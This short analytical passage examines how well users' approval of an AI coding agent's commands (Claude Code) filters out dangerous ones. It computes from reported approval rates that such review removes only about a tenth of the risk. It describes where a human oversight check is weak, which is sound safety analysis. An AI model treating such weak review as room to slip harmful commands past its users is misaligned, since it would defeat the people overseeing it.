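Anthropic's figures suggest that approval is a much weaker signal in everyday use. Claude Code users approved 97% of prompts, and hired testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, a ratio of about 1.1. At those rates, if 1% of requests were harmful, 0.89% of the approved ones would still be harmful, so review would have removed only about a tenth of the risk.

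This ratio is only a rough guide because it mixes real users, whose 97% approval rate includes any harmful commands they approved, with paid testers who had nothing of their own at risk. If real users refused half of the dangerous commands, their ratio would be about 1.9, a little better than the ratio for the short description.

The missing number matters less for the testers. Even if they had approved every harmless command, they would have been only about 1.16 times (100 ÷ 86.4) as likely to approve a harmless command as a harmful one. Their approvals were therefore almost no evidence that a command was safe.
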